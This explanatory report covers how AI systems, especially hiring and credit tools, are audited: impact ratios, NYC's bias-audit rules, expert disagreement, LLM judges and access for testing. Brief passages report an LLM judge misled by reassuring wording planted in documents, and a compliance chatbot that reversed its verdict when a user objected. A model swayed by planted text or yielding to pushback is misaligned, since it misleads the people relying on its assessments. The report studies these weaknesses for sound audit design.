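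The same conflict can arise at the retailer. In the first example, the software put forward 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, for a ratio of 0.73. Suppose that 100 of the men and 55 of the women could do the job well, and that they included everyone the software put forward. The software then put forward 60% of the suitable men (60 of 100) and 60% of the suitable women (33 of 55). It would fail a criterion based on the impact ratio but pass one that requires suitable men and women to have the same chance of being put forward.

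The second criterion depends on the retailer's judgement of who is suitable, so it may be less fair than it sounds. If the retailer judges suitability by years of unbroken employment, it may exclude capable women before it calculates anything. Shop jobs usually need little experience, so the retailer has good reason to start with the impact ratio and ask for an explanation when it is low.

The claim is also much narrower than the original duty. It does not cover age, disability or ethnicity, or an applicant whose CV the software misread. Each of these needs its own criterion, and some parts of "fair to applicants" will have no criterion.

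### The criterion audit

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) developed the criterion audit, a procedure for outside auditors, in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They all work for BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, and they acknowledge that wider use of audits is in their business interest.

A criterion audit is modeled on financial auditing, in which a company prepares its own accounts and an auditor gives an opinion on whether they meet published standards. The auditor first learns what the system does and how the company uses it. The company then submits documents to show that the system meets a public list of criteria. The auditor verifies this evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report on whether the system met each criterion, with an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate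 stating whether it passed or failed.

In this version, the auditor checks the company's tests and does not run new ones. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors can judge tests more impartially if they did not run the tests themselves, but concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

They used the procedure to write criteria for New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools. The criteria have three parts.

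The part on disparate impact covers differences in outcome between groups, whether or not anyone intended them. The company must define the tool, justify its choice of data, explain what counts as a positive outcome and show how uncertain each ratio is. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify the disadvantage, but it does not automatically fail the audit.

The governance part requires a person or committee to be accountable for the risk of bias. They must have influence over product changes and must have started doing the job before the audit began.

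The third part requires a risk assessment less than a year old. The assessment must identify risks of bias at every stage of the system's life and consider them from the viewpoints of several affected groups.

The city asks only for the figures. Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they think an auditor cannot judge the figures without knowing how the company arrived at them. In one of their examples, a hiring tool shows candidates in pages, and those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the first 50 names, and 35 of them are men, the recruiter sees 7% of the men and 3% of the women, so the ratio is 0.43. An auditor who saw only the ratio based on median scores would miss this disparity, but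 a risk assessment that described how recruiters use the list would reveal it.

Some of these criteria are easier to check than others. Two auditors will agree on whether a risk assessment is less than a year old, but they could easily disagree on whether it is "sufficiently rigorous" or whether a justification is "appropriate", terms that both appear in the criteria. Lam and colleagues rely on trained auditors to decide such cases, but they report that little training exists and did not test whether two auditors would reach the same opinion on the same file. They also note that a financial auditor can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which withholds a verdict and explains why. AI auditing has no established equivalent, although auditors will often need one when a company has too little data.

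### Working out an impact ratio

The customary threshold of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on employee selection. As a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the ratio alone does not prove that an employer has broken the law or complied with it.

Suppose an employer selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much such gaps vary by luck. The overall selection rate is 35%, so the calculation is:

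z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.10 / 0.030 ≈ 3.3

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in a thousand times. If the employer instead selects 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the rates and their ratio are the same, but the standard error is 0.15 and z is about 0.7. Chance would then produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

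| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| 60 of 200 (the retailer) | 33 of 150 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 0.51 to 1.06 |
| 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.32 to 1.77 |

The retailer's ratio is the lowest of the three, but its z is below 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The retailer would therefore fail the criterion "the ratio is at least 0.8" but pass the criterion "no statistically significant difference". In the first row, the gap is almost certainly real, but the interval extends above 0.8, so the true ratio could still be acceptable under the first criterion.

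Large samples create the opposite problem. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, selection rates of 40% and 39% give a z of about 2.0, which is just significant, though the ratio is 0.975 and few people would consider the gap serious. A good criterion therefore specifies how to use both the significance test, which shows whether there is likely to be any difference, and the ratio, which shows how big it is.

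Even a detailed criterion can leave a gap. Lam and colleagues require this z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones, but they do not say whether the sample is each group or both together. With 20 men and 20 women, an auditor could choose either test. The z-test gives a probability of 0.51 and Fisher's test gives 0.74, so the choice does not change the result here, but it could in a closer case.

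### What New York City's rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how to measure that bias. If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor must calculate ratios of these rates for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women.

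The employer must publish a summary, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.

The rules do not set a pass mark for deciding whether a tool is acceptable. The notice describes the calculations as consistent with the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule, but it does not adopt that threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One of the worked examples in the notice shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, without comment. Employers must still obey the ordinary laws against discrimination. The duty to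 publish is easy to check, though many employers have posted nothing.

The city's examples also show how unstable the figures for small groups are. In one example, a tool assesses 2,571 people whose sex and ethnicity are known, and only Native American women have a ratio below four-fifths. The tool selects 7 of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their ratio, as long as the summary gives their number, their selection rate and the reason for leaving it out. A careful reader could still work out the ratio from the selection rates.

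In the example with Asian women, Hispanic men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate, 75%. The latter group has four members, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had also done so, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their own results.

An employer can also rely on an audit that uses other employers' records if the employer has contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The city does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose the retailer contributes its 200 men and 150 women, and other customers of the same vendor contribute 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and the tool put forward 600 of each. The combined rates are 660 of 2,200 men (30%) and 633 of 2,150 women (29.4%), so the retailer could publish a ratio of 0.98 even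 though the ratio from its own data is 0.73.

Auditors also have considerable discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also let the auditor decide how to access the tool and interpret the evidence. Before comparing two employers' ratios, a reader needs to check that both measure the same stage of hiring.

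### Problems with the data

Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, found further problems when it built software to automate audits under the New York law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), it reports that companies could use data from anywhere and any period. The mix of groups in some published audits suggested that the data did not come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

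They also want to abolish the 2% exclusion. In the city's 2020 census figures, men of two or more races made up 1.6% of the population and women of two or more races 1.8%, so an auditor could leave out both groups if applicants matched the population. The exclusion removes groups that may be especially vulnerable to bias. But abolishing it would bring back ratios that depend on one or two people, as with the 17 Native American women. Publishing the counts with a confidence interval, or combining several years of an employer's data, would be more informative than either keeping or abolishing the exclusion.

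They also object that a tool's ratio does not show what happened before or after the tool was used. An employer's advert may have reached few older workers, or its managers may have rejected most of the women the tool put forward. Finally, auditors depend on data from the company they are auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of systems in depth, running them with the developers to confirm that the data is genuine. They also describe the law as relying on the "80/20 rule", another name for the four-fifths rule, though they acknowledge that nothing happens to a tool that falls short of it.

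Missing information about applicants is harder to deal with. The city does not let auditors guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, so the calculation excludes people who don't answer those questions. In one of the city's examples, that is 250 people, or about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. If women who expect discrimination are more likely to leave the questions blank, the published ratio could be misleading, and readers couldn't detect it.

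Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Using US census data, Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods under comparison, and the recommendation changed in 37% of cases. When Tomar reran audits with complete labels and a different random starting point, the recommendation differed in 54% of comparisons, partly because the reruns also drew different samples of people. These results show why an auditor should publish how much a result changes when someone repeats the same audit. Because Tomar kept the true labels for measuring the results, the experiment does not establish that missing labels are harmless when an auditor calculates an impact ratio.

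### What a number rewards and what it leaves out

When a criterion is numerical, a rejected applicant's lawyer can recalculate the published ratio, a journalist can compare it with last year's, and the company can't easily redefine success after a bad result. Published figures can also lead to improvements. Metcalf and colleagues describe the *Gender Shades* project, which showed that commercial face analysis systems made the most errors on dark-skinned women. A year later, the systems the project had named were significantly less biased than comparable systems it had not tested.

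The main objection is that once people are judged by a measure, they work to improve the measure, and it stops being a good guide to what it was meant to track. This is known as Goodhart's law. The retailer could raise its ratio from 0.73 to 1.00 by putting forward 44 men instead of 60, since 44 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women are both 22%. That would take away 16 men's chance of an interview without giving one to any more women.

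Tomar found the same pattern in a common correction method, which sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise their error rates. The method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. It narrowed gaps mainly by making the model worse for everyone, which researchers call levelling down.

A second criterion can prevent much of this. Tomar also required accuracy to stay within one percentage point of the uncorrected model's. Only 1.7% of the cases in which this method had narrowed a gap met that requirement. Similarly, the retailer could require that the number of suitable applicants put forward not fall. Each additional criterion makes the figures harder to manipulate but takes more work to check.

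Other harms have hardly any measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI from 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46%, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together for about 90%. Dignity, autonomy and five other principles shared the remaining tenth. Most of the measures examined the model or its output, and many came without guidance on what level should cause concern. An employer that relied on this literature would find dozens of ways to compare selection rates but very few to assess whether applicants feel humiliated when software rejects them seconds after a recorded interview. A tool that humiliated applicants in this way could still have an impact ratio of 1.00, because the ratio only compares selection rates between groups.

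Asking people directly can reveal some problems that statistics don't measure. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play characters of different races, genders and political views, and found 506 everyday situations in which the groups behaved differently. They then asked 500 Americans to compare pairs of cases and choose which deserved review first. People's choices depended less on the size of the difference than on how serious the situation was and how many people it might concern. Some participants noticed insults that selection rates would not reveal, such as agents that portrayed Native American characters as unsociable.

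But the participants also overlooked bias that matched their own expectations. In one case, the agents made women more likely than men to sound an alarm when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as overly fearful, and another thought it was realistic. A company that replaced its ratios with a panel's opinions could no longer detect a bias that the panel shared.

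### Which duties are checkable now

Most duties have one part that is already close to a checkable criterion and another that will depend on judgement however carefully it is worded. Some duties are entirely one kind or the other.

| Duty | What a reader can check now | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for six months | Whether the logs cover every day of the period | Very little |
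| Tell applicants about the system | Whether each version of the application form has a notice | Whether applicants understand it |
| Use representative data | Each group's share of the data and of the applicants | Which groups matter, and how close is close enough |
| Provide competent human oversight | Training records, minutes per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How many missed errors are tolerable |
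| Keep residual risk acceptable | Whether the measured rate is below a limit set in advance | The limit itself |
| Be fair to applicants | Impact ratios and error rates for named groups | Which meaning of fairness suits the job |
| Respect applicants' dignity | Whether applicants can reach a person, and how quickly | Whether the treatment is respectful |

A company can turn even a duty that looks vague, such as human oversight, into a criterion that can be checked. The retailer could place 20 strong CVs near the bottom of the list without telling the recruiters, and set finding at least 15 of them as the pass mark. This can be checked, whereas "recruiters review the ranking" cannot. If the recruiters find only three, the retailer has learned that they mostly follow the software. The pass mark is still a judgement, and the retailer should give its reasons for it.

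The same approach works for the assessment process. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, 2024) reviews impact assessment in fields such as privacy, health and the environment, and draws up a list of questions for judging an organisation's process. A reader can answer some of them from the file, such as whether a named role approves the final assessment or whether the organisation can stop a project that proves too harmful. Others need interpretation, such as whether the assessment begins "early enough" to influence the design. An organisation could instead require the assessment to be finished at least 60 days before it signs the contract. That is easy to check, but a team could meet the deadline and still ignore the findings, so a reader should also ask how the findings changed the design.

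When no threshold makes sense, the organisation can record its judgement in a form that others can challenge. To judge whether its video interviews respect applicants' dignity, the retailer could have two people watch the same ten recordings, interview some of the rejected applicants, and write down their conclusions before discussing them with each other. The file would contain both opinions, the evidence for each, and the reason the retailer preferred one.

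## Checking the documents against the system

Whoever applies the criteria usually works from the company's own documents. Two competent reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same documents. They may also reach the same verdict on documents that do not describe the software in use, and closer reading will not reveal the mismatch.

### How far experts agree on the same file

Companies rarely publish the technical documentation of their AI systems, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses invented documents. A language model wrote 120 excerpts for fictional high-risk systems, covering eight uses that include hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. For each use, it wrote three excerpts on each of five articles of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards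 compliance and told the model to build a specific and subtle violation into each of the others.

Six people then scored the excerpts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student, all of whom listed regulation as a speciality. They attended a training session and were expected to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. Each excerpt had three readers, who each scored it from 1 (very low probability of complying with the article) to 5 (very high) and explained the score in a few sentences.

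The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the scorers disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if someone had dealt out the same scores at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The annotators' alpha was 0.651, so they disagreed about 35% as much as chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. Marino and colleagues call their result moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

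Two annotators caused much of the disagreement. One tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high, and without them alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers kept both in their analysis, because removing people after seeing the results would have made agreement look better than it was. An organisation can detect whether its own reviewers differ mainly in strictness by asking them all to score the same few files before they start.

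### One credit-scoring file, scored 1, 5 and 5

The annotators disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management for a credit-scoring system. One gave it a 1 and the other two gave it a 5.

One common version of alpha squares the gap between each pair of scores. The gaps here are 4, 4 and 0, so the squares are 16, 16 and 0, and their average is about 10.7. Two scores drawn at random from all 360 in the dataset would have an average squared gap of about 4.4. The three trained people who scored this file therefore disagreed more than people scoring different files would on average.

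A company that hired one of these three reviewers at random would have a one-in-three chance of hearing that it was very unlikely to comply, and a two-in-three chance of hearing that it was very likely to. It might rebuild its risk process after the low score or launch the product after a high one. Averaging the scores would not help much, because the mean is 3.7, a score none of the three gave, and the median of 5 hides the disagreement. Hiring more than one reviewer could at least reveal the split. The company could then ask each reviewer which passage decided the score. If they read the law differently, the company needs a clearer criterion. If they assumed different facts about the system, it needs a test to find out which are correct.

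Another excerpt, about a system that predicts traffic hazards, shows how such differences arise. The system was trained mostly on data from wealthy city centres. Outlying districts had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the risk there. The fictional provider had only partly corrected this and warned users in the manual. All three annotators noticed the gap in the data, and they gave compliance scores of 2, 3 and 3. One found the provider's justifications unreasonable, another wanted to know what effect the corrections had had, and the third thought that a warning was not enough.

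The annotators also scored how believable each excerpt was as a real company's document. For the traffic system, they gave scores of 3, 2 and 5. They disagreed less about whether the system complied.

These figures may not apply to professional reviews. The annotators could not question the provider, and they had no court rulings or finished standards to guide them. Experienced auditors with precise criteria might agree more often. But a real file can run to hundreds of pages and contain contradictions, which gives reviewers more to disagree about.

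### Why agreement would not be enough

If all three annotators had given the credit file a 5, their scores would have been reliable but not necessarily valid, because they saw only what the provider had written. If a lender's file states that underwriters spend 20 minutes on each difficult case when they spend three minutes, any number of careful readers could still approve it.

AIReg-Bench deliberately excludes this problem. Its instructions for creating violations ruled out lies and missing details in the documentation, so every planted flaw had to be in the system as described. This is a sensible way to test legal judgement, since a fictional system has no hidden facts to discover. But a reviewer of a real file also has to consider what may be missing from it, and the alpha of 0.651 measures agreement only on judging what is written.

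### What language models can do

Reading files is slow and expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500, which helps explain the interest in giving the work to language models.

Early results were mixed. *Simplifying software compliance* (2025) asked AI tools to find gaps in the documentation of open-source systems and compared their answers with legal experts' answers. It reported important problems with ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, but the answers from DoXpert, a specialised tool, correlated moderately with the experts'.

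Ten models from 2024 and 2025 did much better on AIReg-Bench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the experts' median score on 60% of the files and was within one point on all but 7 of the 120. OpenAI's o3 mini was much too lenient, scoring above the experts on 54% of files and below them on less than 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient overall, but its scores moved further from the experts'. On half the files, the researchers tested whether a model could replace each of three human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven passed for none.

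Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results probably understate what is now possible. The scores measure closeness to the median expert, so on the credit file a model that answered 5 would count as exactly right, although one of the three experts thought the system almost certainly broke the law.

AI models now answer questions about the AI Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the Act. The best specialised products and GPT-5.5 with a simple search tool all met every marking criterion on about 90% of the questions. Only two of the five specialised products consistently beat all the general ones on the overall score, partly because their answers were shorter and cited the law more precisely.

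Some of the assistants' answers that were marked wrong are debatable. Almost all of the assistants failed a question on whether a system that only organises information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. The marking scheme required a clear no, but the assistants tended to answer "not necessarily". That answer is defensible because the exemption for such systems does not apply if they profile people. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this criterion may partly reflect the question writer's preference. The marking scheme also predates the July 2026 amendment, so a good score doesn't show that an assistant knows the current dates.

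Models can also find gaps in written answers. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at the travel technology company Amadeus. It uses fixed rules and a language model to read completed compliance questionnaires. The tool scored 0.83 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a tool misses real gaps or reports false ones. The best alternative they tried scored 0.53. The test covered only 41 answers about nine systems.

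The tool was perfect at one task, checking whether a company keeps its logs for the required six months. It compared the period stated in the questionnaire with the legal minimum. If a company writes "twelve months" but deletes its logs after two, the tool will report no gap.

A company that knows a model will read its file can also word the file to influence the model's judgement. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, had an open-weight model judge adverts for cryptoassets under two British rules. The model judged 74% of ordinary texts correctly on the duty to deliver good outcomes for customers. When Sarkar added reassuring statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss" to adverts that broke this rule, accuracy fell to 27%, although the products had not changed. On the other rule, that adverts must be fair, clear and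 not misleading, the model still got 92% right.

The experiment used only 28 doctored texts, labelled by one person, and newer models may be harder to fool. An organisation can run the same test on its own tool by adding a paragraph of confident compliance language to a file with a known fault and seeing whether the verdict changes.

High agreement between a model and experts can also be weak evidence that the model judges well. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, had GPT-6 Astra write legal requirements for two open-source systems and asked five AI ethics experts to rate 37 of the requirements. A majority of the experts rated each one highly for correctness and for completeness, and so did Claude Opus 5.5. A program that always answered "high" would have matched the majority just as well. On clarity, that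 program would have matched the majority on 35 requirements, while Claude matched it on 31.

The same study shows that alpha can mislead too. Among the five experts, alpha was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness, although any two of them agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a rating was high or low. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, small differences in strictness account for most of the variation that alpha measures. Anyone quoting an agreement figure should therefore show how the scores were spread.

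Five of the 18 sampled requirements for one system, a hiring tool, named code files. None of the experts opened those files. They judged whether the text matched the law, as the study had asked, so even unanimous approval could not show that the code did what the text required.

Products on the market are often weaker than these research tools. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools, most of them questionnaires, and warned of a "false sense of compliance". Ten tools covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the articles on risk management, data, documentation, logging, oversight and accuracy. Some calculated a compliance score using only the user's own answers. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

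For now, models are most useful before a human review. Experts who tested the tool in *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) saw it in that role, and found it weaker on highly technical material and on questions that involve several laws. A model can list missing items, compare figures across a long file and draft questions for staff. It should quote the passage behind each finding so that a person can check it. Counting votes from several models does not establish that their findings are valid. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out that consistent scores from model judges do not show whether the judges detect violations, and it tests them separately on 49 cases with known answers.

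### Five levels of checking

To check whether a file is accurate, a reviewer needs evidence that the file's writer did not select. The table shows five levels of checking, applied to the lender from the earlier examples. According to the lender's file, underwriters spend 20 minutes on each applicant who has no rent records, and the model wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy applicants in that group.

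| Level | What the reviewer does | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Compares the promised 20 minutes with the budget for underwriters | Gaps, contradictions and weak reasoning | Anything the file omits or misstates |
| Interviewing staff | Asks underwriters, without their manager present, how they handle a case | Daily practice that differs from the file | Faults that staff don't know about or won't mention |
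| Rerunning tests | Repeats the provider's test on the same data, then on new applicants | Wrong calculations and selective reporting | Whether the tested version is the one in use |
| Testing the live system | Submits invented applications and reads the time stamps in the logs | How the current version treats cases the reviewer chose | Cases nobody thought to try, and what happens to people afterwards |
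| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Checks a year or more later who repaid, complained or won a review | Whether the assessment foresaw the real effects | Harm that occurs before the results arrive |

Interviews take little effort and often turn up useful information. If an underwriter mentions that she decides 60 of these cases in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, and the file is wrong. She may also know the reason, such as a vacancy the lender never filled or software that marks cases as urgent after ten minutes.

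To rerun a test, a reviewer needs to know exactly which test produced the published figure, and companies can lose track of this. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a review at the bank BNP Paribas in which someone asked how a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. Staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers that had produced the score. Staff at the bank wrote the release documents after the test run, so a document could lose its link to the evidence when someone repeated or updated the run. The team built a tool that generates the report directly from the run and records which run it used.

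How much a reviewer can learn also depends on what they can access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares four kinds of access. Reviewers can use training data to find out whether a group is under-represented, but developers can build very different models from the same data. The training procedure shows the goal the developer set for the system. Around 2017, for example, one formula in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread more emotional content. The company noticed the problem in 2019, and outside review of the formula might have made it justify that choice earlier. A plan of the system's structure shows how its parts connect, though two systems with the same structure can behave differently.

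Only the fourth kind, access to the finished model, shows how that model behaves. The paper therefore argues that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs, as a safety tester can crash a car without seeing the factory's drawings. Such testing exposes few trade secrets and still works after the developer changes the internal design. It doesn't show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully, so reviewers who need to know that must ask for more information.

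At the lender, a reviewer could submit 200 pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one in each pair includes a good record of rent payments. Suppose the model accepts both applications in 160 pairs and rejects only the one without a rent record in the other 40. The reviewer then knows that a missing record alone can lead the model to reject an application. But the test can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because invented applicants have no loan repayments to check.

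The paper states confidently that the answers to such queries match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the reviewer queries the version used for customers, with the same settings. A provider could supply last year's model, by accident or on purpose, or the lender could use a higher cut-off than the one in the test. The reviewer should resubmit the applications behind some real decisions in the logs and check that the results match.

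Systems also change after a review. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and looks up its answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the assessment, the company updates the collection, and the share of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. The assessment file still gives the old figure, and because the model itself hasn't changed, nobody orders a new assessment. Paul and Nandy propose 43 automatic checks that run before and after each release. On two company systems, these checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour. However, Paul and Nandy designed both the checks and the comparison, and automatic checks can find only the kinds of fault someone has written a rule for.

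### Who has to prove what

A reviewer with good access still needs a rule for interpreting the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The choice of presumption works like the burden of proof in court.

In the earlier test, a credit model wrongly rejected 12 of 200 thin-file applicants, or 6%, against a limit of 8%. If the law presumes that the model complies, the auditor has to show that the true rate is above 8%. A result of 6% doesn't show that, so the model passes. The model fails if the provider has to show that the true rate is below 8%, because a sample this small can't rule out a rate of 8% or more.

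Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact and still publish opposite verdicts. Before anyone runs the test, the criterion should specify who has to prove what. When the provider controls the data, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the provider, because it can then gain by collecting more data. If the auditor has to prove a breach, the provider gains by keeping the sample small.

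### What happened to environmental predictions

Environmental assessors have the longest record of written predictions about harm, and a few researchers have checked whether the predictions came true. In 1984, the British researcher Ronald Bisset reported on four projects whose environmental statements contained 791 predictions. He could check only 77 of them and judged 57 to be probably accurate, which is 74% of those he could check but only 7% of the total.

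Vague wording was a large part of the problem. In 1987, the political scientist Paul Culhane published a study of 239 forecasts from 29 American statements. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third closely matched what happened. Many were so vague that almost any result would have fit them.

Ralf Buckley's 1991 Australian study looked only at numerical predictions that could be tested. Their accuracy averaged 44%, measured by how close the predicted size of an effect was to its actual size. It averaged 33% for effects that turned out worse than predicted and 53% for the others. An assessor who wants a project to go ahead may well be tempted to choose the milder estimate, although honest uncertainty could also produce some of this pattern.

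A prediction can turn out wrong because the assessment worked. If the lender predicts 600 wrong rejections among applicants without rent records, and then sends all of those applicants to an underwriter, the real number may be far lower. To distinguish this from a bad assessment, the lender must record how many wrong rejections it expected with and without the underwriter's review.

The lender can also avoid the problem Bisset encountered by wording each prediction as strictly as a criterion. For example, it could predict that reviewers will overturn no more than 5% of rejections in this group between January and December 2028, as recorded in the appeals database.

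### The implants that did not match their file

Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, audited the company's quality system and examined the design file, which described an approved medical-grade silicone gel. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

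TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a certifier (a "notified body") had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left national law to determine when a failure to do so makes a notified body liable to patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year,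 while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The ruling leaves a gap, because a certifier that looks only at documents and announced demonstrations may never see the evidence that would oblige it to look further. In 2017, EU lawmakers dealt with this for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

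PIP committed deliberate fraud, while most AI providers whose files are inaccurate will have failed to update them, but the same kind of check can catch both. Invoices for silicone were useful evidence because PIP had not written them to persuade a certifier. A reviewer of an AI system can look for similar records, such as payroll data for underwriters, automatic logs of software versions, or complaints to the call centre. Most hiring and credit tools will get less outside checking than PIP's implants did, because under the AI Act their providers assess themselves. A buyer who wants more checking has to put access and testing rights in the contract.

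### Signs that a document does not describe the real system

None of these signs proves that a file is wrong, but each is a good reason to move from reading to testing.

- The file doesn't identify the version it describes, or the version number differs from the one in the logs.
- Nobody can trace an important figure back to a dated test run.
- The system's data, prompts or cut-off have changed since the assessment, but the error rates are the same to the last decimal place.
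- The promised work doesn't fit the staff available, as with 20-minute reviews by someone who decides 60 cases a day.
- The text repeats the wording of the law but names no people, databases or dates.
- The file refers to code, logs or annexes that no reviewer has opened.
- Staff who use the system describe a different procedure, or have never seen the document.
- The file records no failed test, rejected idea or complaint, even though the system has been in use for a year.

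## Choosing, paying and instructing outside reviewers

To test the system rather than only read a file, a reviewer needs time, access and little reason to please the organisation under review. In most schemes, that organisation chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and decides what to hand over. Laws try to limit this conflict of interest by defining who counts as independent. The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

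### Canada's peer review, step by step

Canada's federal government had never reviewed automated decision systems in this way when its 2019 directive made peer review compulsory for the riskier ones. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, it asked two of the university's researchers, Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, to design a procedure. They found no other country doing such reviews, so they borrowed from privacy and environmental assessments and from the boards that vet research ethics. Their report became a key source for the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which sets out this procedure:

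1. The department confirms that it needs a review, which is compulsory from level II on the impact questionnaire.
2. It looks for reviewers. Levels II and III require at least one expert and level IV at least two, although the guide strongly recommends several at every level. Reviewers should have technical knowledge, such as statistics or machine learning, and ethical knowledge, such as privacy or inclusion. Each needs at least five years' relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts.
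3. It checks the candidates for conflicts of interest and signs an agreement on scope, dates and what they will deliver.
4. It hands over the completed questionnaire and supporting documents. These include the system's design and source code, information about the data, the results of bias tests, privacy and security assessments, and a summary of what the people it consulted said.
5. The reviewers check the questionnaire first. If an answer doesn't match the evidence, they stop until the department has dealt with it.
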